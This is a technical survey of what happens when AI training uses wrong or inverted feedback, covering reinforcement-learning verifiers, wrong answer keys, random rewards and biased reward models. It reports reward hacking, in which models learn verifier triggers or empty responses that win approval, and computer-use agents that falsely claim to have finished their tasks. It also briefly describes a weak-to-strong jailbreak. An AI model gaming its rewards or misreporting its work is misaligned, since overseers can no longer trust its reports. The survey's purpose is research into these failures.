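Both methods make the insult rare, but inverting the anti-expert alone usually produces nonsense. The anti-expert is wrong about politeness but right about grammar and meaning, so inverting its predictions also favors ungrammatical and meaningless text. There are also far more ways to write nonsense than to write a polite sentence, so avoiding what the anti-expert would write gives little guidance about what to write instead. Subtracting the anti-expert from the expert cancels what they have in common, so where the two agree, the correction is zero and the base model's predictions are unchanged.

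An experiment with model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, shows a similar contrast. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 on toxic text, measured how its weights changed, and subtracted that change from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. They also trained the model directly to make toxic text less likely, which pushes it away from the bad examples without a reference point. This removed the toxic outputs but destroyed the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

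Subtraction can still go wrong when α is large. Suppose the anti-expert in the example gave "Tuesday" a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, a tiny difference that could easily be an accident of training. With an α of 3, the correction would multiply the word's probability by 1,000 before rescaling, and it would end up at about 41%. *Contrastive Decoding* (Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues, 2022), which subtracts a small model's scores from those of a large one, prevents this by considering only words to which the large model gives at least a tenth of the probability of its most likely word. In the example, that would exclude "Tuesday".

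Later work used the same arithmetic to transfer skills between models. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), also by Alisa Liu and colleagues, takes the difference between a small model's scores before and after training and adds it to the scores of a much larger model that hasn't had that training. With Llama 2, the method closed 88% of the performance gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and the version its developer trained for chat.

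The formula works only if the user knows which model is the bad one. Swapping the expert and anti-expert makes toxic text more likely. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues used the difference between a small unsafe model and a small safe one to make a much larger model answer harmful requests.

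## Experiments with wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

Preference labels usually form a fixed data set, but in reinforcement learning the model generates the responses that the verifier scores. When the verifier rewards one kind of response, the model produces more of that kind for it to score later. A small tendency in the verifier's scores can therefore build up over thousands of training steps and make the model better or worse.

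### Why the sign of J decides the outcome

Rad and colleagues derive this build-up for GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. Let b be the share of the model's responses to a prompt that are bad, and let σ be the standard deviation of the verifier's scores. After GRPO's normalisation, good responses are ahead of bad ones by J/σ on average. A training step then changes the log-odds of a bad response, ln(b/(1 − b)), in proportion to

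−b(1 − b) · J/σ

The factor b(1 − b) is there because the model learns from the contrast between good and bad responses, and the contrast is greatest when both are common. Converting log-odds back into a share multiplies the result by b(1 − b) again. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, then

change in b = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²

As long as the model gives some good and some bad responses, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. The size of J affects only the speed. Training with a verifier whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

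With an inverted verifier, training therefore runs at the same speed in the opposite direction. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) extends this to a verifier that reverses all its verdicts on a group with probability q. The average normalised score is then 1 − 2q times the correct one. If q is 30%, the average score is 40% of its correct size. If q is 80%, it is 60% of its correct size but has the wrong sign, which inversion would fix.

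Real training programs don't have this exact symmetry. GRPO limits (or "clips") how much one update can change the probability of each word, and the limit works differently for increases and decreases, so reversing the scores doesn't always exactly reverse the update. Plesner and colleagues' program also gives −0.25 to any response that lacks a properly marked block of code, regardless of the test results. If three responses earn 1, 0 and −0.25, reversing the test results gives 0, 1 and −0.25. This exception is useful because a developer who inverts a verifier rarely wants to reward malformed responses.

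The formula also implies that inversion works best early. Suppose 12.8% of a model's responses to a prompt are right, and a misleading verifier reduces this to 0.16%. If the developer then inverts the verifier, b will change almost 5,000 times more slowly than it would have at the start, because the model hardly ever produces a right response to reward. Going back to the original model would be much faster. If the share of right responses reaches zero, inverting the verifier can't restore them.

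Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the penalty stops the collapse partway, but the model still ends up worse than it started if J is negative.

### What happened below zero

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. Tests checked each program, and the researchers changed some of the verdicts at random to produce a chosen value of J. They did five runs of 1,410 steps at each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on its first attempt.

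| Good programs approved | Bad programs approved | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts, but the collapse is surprisingly large. A J of −0.1 should push the model only a tenth as hard as a perfect verifier, yet it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the model wrote more programs that exceeded the length limit as it got worse. The software scored these as zero even if they were on the right track, which could have lowered the true J further.

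These experiments imply that inversion would work, but they don't test it directly. The lowest J was −0.1, and none of the reported runs inverts that verifier. But because the errors were random, some runs are equivalent to inversion. Inverting a verifier that approves 10% of good programs and 80% of bad ones gives one that approves 90% of good programs and 20% of bad ones. The table includes this second verifier, which raised the model's score to 18.6%. The equivalence doesn't extend to real verifiers, because their errors depend on what the model writes.

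Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, trained a model with a fully reversed reward. They generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and scored Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers from 0 to 1 by how close they were to correct. In one version, they replaced each score with one minus that score. The model improved steadily with the correct reward and quickly collapsed with the reversed one. Each reward is the inversion of the other, so this directly shows that inversion can rescue training when the reward is perfectly reversed. It is the easiest case to invert, because the researchers knew the reward was reversed and the reversal never changed.

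Reversing written criteria has a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an AI judge scored open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Negating the rubric cut the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving out some of the criteria lowered it much less.

The best-known reversal happened by accident at OpenAI in 2019, when a code change reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training GPT-2 to write text that human raters liked. A reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the penalty for moving away from ordinary language, and the text stayed fluent. The raters' instructions were to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write little else. The researchers were asleep during training and found out when it had finished. The raters' judgements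 were sound throughout, and restoring the sign was enough to make them useful again.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong answer keys

A verifier for mathematics often compares the model's final answer with a key. If the key is wrong, the verifier rewards only the wrong answer in the key, whereas a verifier with a correct key but reversed verdicts rewards every wrong answer.

Suppose the answer key has a wrong answer for a question, and a fraction f of the model's wrong responses give that answer. The verifier then approves none of the right responses and a fraction f of the wrong ones, so its J is −f. After inversion, it approves all of the right responses and a fraction 1 − f of the wrong ones, so its J is f.

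Imagine that a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong responses to such a question.

| | f = 0.6 | f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses that match the key | 60 | 2 |
| Right responses approved after inversion | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong responses approved after inversion | 40 | 98 |
| Share of approved responses that are right | 71% | 51% |
| J after inversion | 0.6 | 0.02 |

Inverting the key rejects many of the wrong responses if most of them share one mistake, but it accepts almost every response if the mistakes are scattered. GRPO would then get little training signal, since 92% of groups of eight responses would contain no match and every response in them would get the same score. Averaged over all groups of eight, right responses would score about 1.18 higher than wrong ones after normalisation when f is 0.6, but only 0.05 higher when f is 0.02.

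A low f also makes a wrong key less harmful when nobody inverts it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* argues more generally that a label affects training only if the model can produce responses that match it. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where the model's most common answer served as the key. At the start of training, only 37% of these keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong responses rarely matched a wrong key.

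The most damaging answer keys are therefore likely to contain mistakes that the model tends to make. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the right answers to some questions with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models did about as well as with a correct key. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced. Llama models got worse results on those subjects when 50% or more were replaced, as did Qwen models on less familiar problems about graphs.

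The value of f may explain part of this tolerance. If a share w of the keys is wrong, the average J across questions is

(1 − w) − w · f

With 70% of the keys wrong, the average is still positive if f is below 0.43. When f is 0.6, it reaches zero at 62.5% wrong keys, and when f is 0.02, it stays positive up to 98%. The average is only a rough guide, because what the model learns from one question may not carry over equally to the others.

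A model's earlier training also affects whether it can improve despite wrong rewards. Llama's reward during training was almost the same however many answer keys were wrong, which suggests that it memorised wrong answers as easily as right ones. After the researchers trained a small Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions, it could improve even with 70% of the keys wrong.

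Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used only wrong keys. They started with a data set from earlier work, whose keys were supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They removed 16.4% of the entries, mostly because the "wrong" answers were right but written differently or missing from an incomplete list of solutions. They then trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9 points lower than when trained with correct keys on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two other sets.

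With one attempt per problem, the model did better than before training, although every key was wrong and J could not have been positive. This is probably because a response can match a key, right or wrong, only if it presents its answer in the expected format, so the reward still favored that format. Rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box worked at least as well. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys did worse than the original model, so it had not become better at mathematics.

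Inverting a wrong answer key rewards every response that contains no answer, because such a response never matches the original key. To avoid this, a developer would have to reject malformed responses first and invert only the remaining verdicts. Neither Zhu and Kang nor Rahman and colleagues report trying this.

Results were even worse when Zhu and Kang used a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the key, with the model ending 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. Here f is close to zero, so the theory predicts random drift rather than steady decline. GRPO may cause the decline by giving too much weight to rare chance matches. If one response in a group of 16 matches the key by luck, it gets a normalised score of 3.87, and the model is trained strongly toward that response.

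Wrong answer keys are also common outside experiments. Zhu and Kang checked 600 tasks in which a model has to write a database query, and corrected 372 (62%) of them. Five models scored 5–12% lower when trained on the original tasks than on the corrected ones. That error rate alone would not justify inversion, since a faulty key makes J negative only if it rewards the model's wrong answers more often than its right ones.

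### How much noise training tolerates

Reversing the rewards for a minority of questions can do surprisingly little harm. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained with rewards reversed for some questions and correct for the rest. Gupta and Joshi give the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 4.82% on MATH-500. It reached 75.85% with correct rewards and 72.02% with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. With 50% reversed, it failed to learn.

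This is an extreme form of context-dependent wrongness, since J is −1 on 40% of the questions and 1 on the rest, which averages to 0.2. The model learned mostly from the questions where J is 1.

Other models are more sensitive to wrong rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J still averaged 0.4, for which the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Gupta and Joshi also cite a comparison of AI judges in which those with 81% accuracy or less made the trained model worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. A positive average J evidently does not guarantee improvement in practice.

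The pattern of the errors also matters. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each, and scored it by the share of tests its programs passed. Training with correct rewards raised this score from about 49% to 89%. When the verifier reversed all its verdicts for a random 20% of groups, the final score was within one point of the score with correct rewards. It was two points lower when 30% of groups were reversed, and dropped substantially at 40% and above.

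They also compared different kinds of error at the same rate of 10%. Reversing whole groups hardly changed the final score (88.3%, against 88.4% with correct rewards). Reversing individual responses lowered it to 86.3%, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 85.2%. In a reversed group, the verifier still separates good responses from bad ones, and the many correct groups outweigh the reversed ones. Errors within a group make good and bad responses harder to tell apart. Most of these settings had only two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

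Formulas that correct the reward for known error rates offer limited protection against systematic errors, because they assume errors are random. Zhu and Kang found that such corrections did no better than plain GRPO when half the answer keys contained the model's own mistakes.

### Why random rewards sometimes help

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that rewards unrelated to the right answer could make a model much better at mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Answer keys containing wrong answers also helped. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The finding seems to suggest that wrong feedback is useful even without inversion. Researchers have offered three explanations for it.

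Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, which they argued favours responses the model already tends to give. In their account, Qwen's tendency to reason in the style of computer code works well on these problems, so random rewards would strengthen that tendency without teaching the model anything new.

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the MATH-500 problems during training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of problems published after Qwen, both rates were zero. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement on generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data.

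They also explain how clipping could make a model more likely to give memorised answers. With a typical setting, a word's probability can rise by at most a fifth in one update. A word at 50% can therefore rise only to 60%, but a word at 85% would not reach its limit until 102%, so clipping never restricts its rise. As a result, random updates tend to raise the probability of words that were already likely, including those in memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

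Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both accounts in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that with realistic settings the effect of clipping is at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary random updates. When they turned clipping off, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved more. Other models also improved. Without clipping, the score of a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply as training became unstable.

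Their own explanation is that strong models benefit because they already get most responses right, so random rewards go to wrong responses less often. On harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed no clear improvement. The explanation accounts for why random rewards harm strong models less, but it is less clear why they would help, since right and wrong responses still receive the same reward on average. The Llama result doesn't rule out memorisation either, because both the original Llama and the model it learned from show signs of having seen MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues note.

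A later experiment suggests that the instructions alone can be enough to raise accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on "questions" made of random text. When the random text came with an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, the model's accuracy on real questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The gain depended on keeping the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The model can't have learned any mathematics from this, so training must have brought out an ability it already had, perhaps partly by teaching it to answer in the right form.

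The dispute remains open, but none of the explanations supports inversion. A random reward has a J of zero, and inverting it produces another random reward, so any improvement would be the same with or without inversion. The gains from wrong keys came from using them unchanged, whereas under the theory of inversion they should be reversed. Wu and colleagues' fully reversed reward, the only one of these with a strong negative signal, caused a collapse.

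The dispute affects how to test inversion. If a model improves after a developer inverts the verifier, random rewards might have produced the same improvement. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing results with those from random rewards and from rewards for format alone, using more than one family of models and problems published after the models were released.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

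Random errors don't depend on what the model writes, but many real errors depend on particular words or formats, which a model can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a verifier for arithmetic problems wrongly approved any response containing the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. When the trigger was instead the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect.

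A test of the verifier before training could easily miss this problem. Suppose the verifier approves every right response and the 1% of wrong ones that contain the trigger, so its J is 0.99. Once the model puts the trigger in every response, the verifier approves everything and J falls to 0. Inverting the verifier then would make it reject everything.

AI judges have similar weaknesses. One judge tended to approve responses that began with a phrase typical of careful reasoning, and a model trained on its verdicts ended up responding with only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge mistakenly approved.

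Inversion can create a weakness of this kind in a judge that didn't have one. For example, a judge might fall for a popular misconception but still reject empty responses:

| Response | Approved by the judge | Approved after inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong but fluent | 70% | 30% |
| Empty | 0% | 100% |

If empty responses are rare at the start, J is close to −0.5, which suggests that inverting the rewards will help. It does at first, because right responses earn more than the average. But once most responses are right, the average reward is about 0.8, and empty responses still earn 1. If the model produces an empty response, training will make such responses more common until most responses are empty. Inversion reversed the judge's correct verdict on empty responses along with its wrong verdict on the misconception, much as inverting an anti-expert language model makes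 nonsense likely. Rejecting empty and malformed responses before inverting the rewards for the rest would prevent this failure, though the model might find other bad responses that earn high rewards.

Checks by a reliable verifier help only if they are frequent. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct verifier on every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse required using one on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

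### Verifiers whose error rates shift

Even without a trigger, a verifier's error rates can change because the model's mistakes become harder to spot. In a study by Zhou and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, one verifier rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's. The same verifier also rejected 49% of the right responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

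If those rates held together, the verifier would approve 51% of the right responses to hard problems. It approved 32% of the weak model's wrong responses and 83% of the strong model's, so its J on these problems would be 0.19 for the weak model and −0.32 for the strong one. If a model improved that much during training, a developer who had sensibly decided not to invert the verifier at the start would be training the model in the wrong direction by the end. The study compared different models rather than following one through training, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

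Gupta and Joshi report a training run that used the model's most common answer as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps. The reward kept rising, so a developer watching only that number would have thought the model was steadily improving.

The opposite change would make an inversion chosen at the start harmful later. Suppose a judge approves long responses and rejects short ones. Early in training, the model rambles when it is confused, so 20% of its right responses and 60% of its wrong ones are long. The judge's J is −0.4, so the developer inverts it. The model learns to stop rambling, and soon its only long responses are those that work carefully through a hard problem. Now 40% of its right responses and 10% of its wrong ones are long, so the original judge's J is 0.3. The inverted judge's J is −0.3, and it is training the model to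 skip its working.

In this example the judge never changed, and inverting its feedback helped create the conditions that made the inversion wrong. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. A developer who relies on inversion would also need to measure them during training, because a measurement at the end would reveal the change only after the model had learned from it.

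## AI judges that score below chance

Before using an AI judge in training, a developer can audit it on items with known answers. Recent audits have found many judges and reward models that score below 50% on some set of items, but inverting all of a model's outputs would be a mistake in most of these cases.

### Leniency and strictness that look like inversion

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-using agents, AI systems that operate websites and apps for a user. Each judge read the text record of an agent's run, looked at the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. The hardest part of the test, OSReward-Hard, has 284 runs, and the human annotators had at first disagreed about most of them. About 30% of the 284 runs were successes.

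Qwen3-VL-235B was right about only 31.4% of these runs, so reversing its verdicts would raise its accuracy to 68.6%. But it accepted 97.7% of the successes and 97.5% of the failures, so its J is almost zero. The reversed judge would reject nearly every run and be slightly less accurate than one that rejected them all.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
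| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 30.3% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 58.1% | 43.0% | 35.4% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 90.7% | 82.8% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 97.7% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| Rejecting everything | 69.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Eleven of the 27 judges were right less than half the time on these runs, yet none had a negative J. GPT-5 and GPT-4o told good runs from bad ones about equally well, but their accuracies differ by 19 points because GPT-4o is much more lenient and most of the runs are failures.

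On the full set of 1,019 runs, Qwen3-VL-235B accepted 99.1% of the successes and 45.1% of the failures, for a J of 0.54. A developer who inverted its verdicts because of its score on the hard runs would turn a usable judge into one that scores below chance on the full set.

The judges were lenient because they relied mainly on the agent's own account of what it had done, and many of the hard failures end with the agent wrongly claiming to have finished. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, about three times as many as any change to the screenshots. Sun and colleagues suggest telling judges to check explicitly that the task is complete, but haven't tested this.

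Strictness can have a similar effect on a graded scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared AI judges with human raters on several sets, including learners' essays rated on five levels. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human level 14.1% of the time, while random guessing would average 20%. The human raters put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, but none of the first five judges tested put more than 4.2% there. The AI ratings still tended to rise with the human ones, so they need to be shifted upward, and inverting the scale would make them worse.

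Some scores just below 50% may be bad luck. In Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the small model Qwen3-1.7B chose the better response in 46.3% of 419 deliberately difficult pairs. Someone tossing a coin would score that low or lower about 7% of the time. The same model was right 77.9% and 62.5% of the time on two other sets of pairs. Its choices on the difficult set also depended partly on position, since 32% of them changed when the two responses swapped places.

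### When the better answer has the plainer style

Reward models provide clearer examples of scores below chance. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests them on pairs of a better and a worse response, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The better response has the richer style in Easy pairs, the same style as the worse one in Normal pairs, and the plainer style in Hard pairs. Most reward models did no better than guessing on the Hard pairs, and a leading one, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 46.6%.

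The problem persists. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on the Hard pairs and on a new set, Arena-StyleConflict, which contains 1,000 pairs of real chatbot responses. In each pair, a person preferred the shorter response, and the other was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting.

| Reward model | All Hard pairs | Hard, chat | Hard, mathematics | Hard, safety | Arena-StyleConflict |
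|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60% | 32% | 49% | 84% | 23% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 49% | 33% | 26% | 94% | 36% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 45% | 17% | 32% | 79% | 20% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58% | 19% | 67% | 77% | 51% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 51% | 30% | 31% | 90% | 34% |

All five models score far below 50% on the Hard chat pairs, so their scores are anti-correlated with quality there. But the researchers selected or built these pairs so that the plainer response is always the right one. A judge that always chose the longer response would score 0% on Arena-StyleConflict. A score of 20% therefore indicates a strong preference for long or heavily formatted responses, but it doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong about pairs not selected this way.

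In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report all three settings for a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. The last column of the table gives the model's scores after their correction to the training data.

| Pairs | Original | Every verdict reversed | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 12.4% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 29.4% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 57.6% | 56.6% |
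| Average | 66.9% | 33.1% | 66.4% |

Reversing every verdict improves accuracy on Hard pairs but greatly reduces it on Easy and Normal pairs. The log-odds of the original scores are almost evenly spaced, at 1.96 for Easy, 0.88 for Normal and −0.31 for Hard. The model behaves roughly as if being better added 0.9 to a response's log-odds of being chosen and having the richer style added 1.1. On Hard pairs the worse response has the richer style, so the model chooses it more often than not.

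Inverting the judge reverses the sign of both values, even though the sign for quality was correct. Reversing only the style preference would swap the Easy and Hard scores, which doesn't help if the two kinds of pair are equally common. Removing the style preference would bring all three scores to about 70%.

The original model's accuracy also varied widely within the Hard pairs. It chose the right response in 21.4% of the mathematics pairs, but in 96.9% of those where the right response was a refusal. Inverting its choices on all Hard pairs would make it much better at judging mathematics, but it would also make it almost always favour complying with dangerous requests.

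A user couldn't reverse the model's verdicts on Hard pairs alone, because identifying those pairs requires knowing which response is better. The user can see only whether the model chose the plainer or the richer response. If Easy and Hard pairs are equally common, this model is right 77% of the time when it chooses the plainer response and 60% of the time when it chooses the richer one. Both figures are above 50%, so the user should give verdicts for the richer response less weight but not reverse them.

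Reversing the model's choices of the richer response would help only if the plainer response were better in more than 60% of these pairs. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the richer response is more often the better one in open preference data sets, where raters chose the longer response 56–63% of the time. Some of those choices may reflect the raters' own bias towards length.

### Correcting one preference at a time

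Wang and colleagues changed the weight of each training pair to correct their reward model. They sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model and recorded how well each copy fitted every training pair and each group of test pairs. If the copies that fit a training pair better also tend to do better on the Hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should raise the Hard score. The researchers calculated weights that would raise the Hard score but lower the Easy one, and retrained the model with them.

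As part of the correction, the researchers swapped the labels of the training pairs that received a negative weight, which were only about 5.3% of the 74,508 pairs. In log-odds, the value of the richer style fell from about 1.1 to 0.4, while the value of being better fell only from 0.9 to 0.8.

The correction raised accuracy on Hard chat pairs from 29.9% to 65.9% but barely changed it on Hard programming pairs. On Easy pairs with harmless requests that a model should answer, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The better response in these pairs is usually a full answer and the worse one a short refusal, so a model that has learned to penalize length is more likely to prefer the refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal.

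Part of the gain on Hard pairs is also to be expected, because the researchers calculated the weights from the test pairs themselves. On a different test, RewardBench 2, which they used only to choose their settings, accuracy fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%.

Liu and colleagues edit a finished reward model instead of retraining it. The last step of such a model multiplies the numbers that represent a response by a set of weights to produce a score. Their method finds the direction in those numbers that goes with an attribute, such as length, and multiplies the score's dependence on that direction by

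1 − λ

A λ of 0.5 halves the dependence, and a λ of 1 removes it. A λ of 1.5 reverses the dependence at half its original strength, so a model that favoured length starts to penalise it.

For the smallest reward model, the method used a λ of 1.5 for length on Arena-StyleConflict and 0.5 on the Hard pairs. The program uses the largest edit that lowers accuracy on ordinary preference data by at most two percentage points. On the Hard pairs it had already edited two other attributes, which left less of that two-point limit for the length edit. The different values therefore don't mean that length was misleading in one set and merely overrated in the other.

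Combining several such edits raised average accuracy across the five models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the Hard pairs and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. Two small language models trained with one edited reward model wrote shorter responses than when trained with the original reward model. An AI evaluator rated one language model's responses slightly better and the other's about the same.

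A correction that works for one reward model may push another in the wrong direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how often five reward models chose right solutions to school mathematics problems over wrong ones. A language model then padded the right solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model chose the right solution more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose it less often. Applying the older model's length penalty to these newer models would make their error worse.

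Removing the direction associated with length reduced both kinds of error. The same method did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to favour responses that agree with the user. An AllenAI reward model preferred the user's wrong suggestion on 58.3% of questions that it otherwise got right, but it preferred the user's suggestion 99.6% of the time when that suggestion was right. If preferring the suggestion counts as approving it, J is 0.41, so the model's agreement with the user is still evidence that the user is right, which is a reason not to invert its verdicts.

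### Inverting a judge for some types of bias

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) inverted an AI judge, but only for the types of question on which its judgments tended to be wrong. They wanted to train a language model on human choices without teaching it human cognitive biases. In a famous example of such a bias, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

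The main experiment used about 29,000 questions covering 29 types of bias. The researchers reduced each question to two answers, one sound and one biased. They simulated the human choices by creating four labels for each training question, three for the biased answer and one for the sound one, so only 25% of the labels were right.

The judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. It compared the two answers in both orders and estimated how likely each was to be the biased one. Horter and colleagues checked 20 examples of each type of bias, which was enough to detect a badly reversed judge, and inverted the judge's scores for the types where the scores pointed the wrong way.

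Next, they used the judge's scores to set the rationality parameter, β, separately for each label. If D is the estimated probability that the chosen answer is the biased one, then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−30(0.4 − D)))

A choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and one with a D of 0.6 gets 0.002. The reward model multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores by β, so it learns almost nothing from a choice with a very low β. Because β can't be negative, the method never inverts a human label and only reduces the influence of choices that look biased.

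Roughly speaking, the sound label outweighs the three biased labels once each biased label has less than a third of the sound label's weight. Giving every label the same β leaves the ratio of biased to sound weight at three to one, and fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than the usual value of 1.

The researchers used the resulting reward model to train a language model with GRPO and tested the language model on 2,900 new questions. Before training, it gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

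| Biased labels for each sound one | Sound answers after ordinary training | Sound answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, adjusting β raised the share of sound answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four types on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, and so almost random, the gain was at most one point, though the judge did no further harm.

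After corrections to its direction, the judge also supplied most of the information about which answers were sound. On separate pairs, it identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time, more often than the trained model gave the sound answer. The method did not learn from the fact that the human labels were usually wrong.

Reversing every human label would have been a simpler fix. With three biased labels for each sound one, it would have produced three sound labels for each biased one. Ordinary training followed the biased majority almost completely, so it would probably have followed a sound majority just as closely. The researchers didn't report a comparison with reversal. With equal numbers of sound and biased labels, reversal would have been useless, but adjusting β still helped a great deal.

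Down-weighting can also work without inverting the judge's scores. In a smaller experiment with eight types of bias, GPT-5.2 was over 93% accurate on every type, so the researchers left its scores as they were. The model trained with down-weighting gave the sound answer 49.2% of the time, compared with about 10% after ordinary training, but the test had only 21 questions.

Real human choices would be harder to handle than the simulated ones, because people fall for some biases more often than others and real pairs don't always contain one sound answer and one biased answer. The researchers also acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI judge decides that someone's stated choice isn't what they really prefer. They limited the method to biases that psychologists have studied for many years.

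### Why agreement between judges doesn't show the direction

A developer might compare a judge with other judges, instead of checking examples by hand, to find out whether it scores above or below chance. This takes less work but, as with human raters, it fails if the judges share a bias, such as a preference for heavy formatting.

AI judges share many errors, as Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found with panels of language models. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same with Jev, a judge of a different design that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human ratings, 84 in total, and gave the same items to three language models. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three developers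 repeated it 94.8% of the time.

On all seven sets, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The human labels may explain some of this, since raters disagree with one another and may follow conventions that the judges' instructions left out. But a developer who relied on the majority of judges would have to conclude that the human labels were unreliable, even if they were correct.

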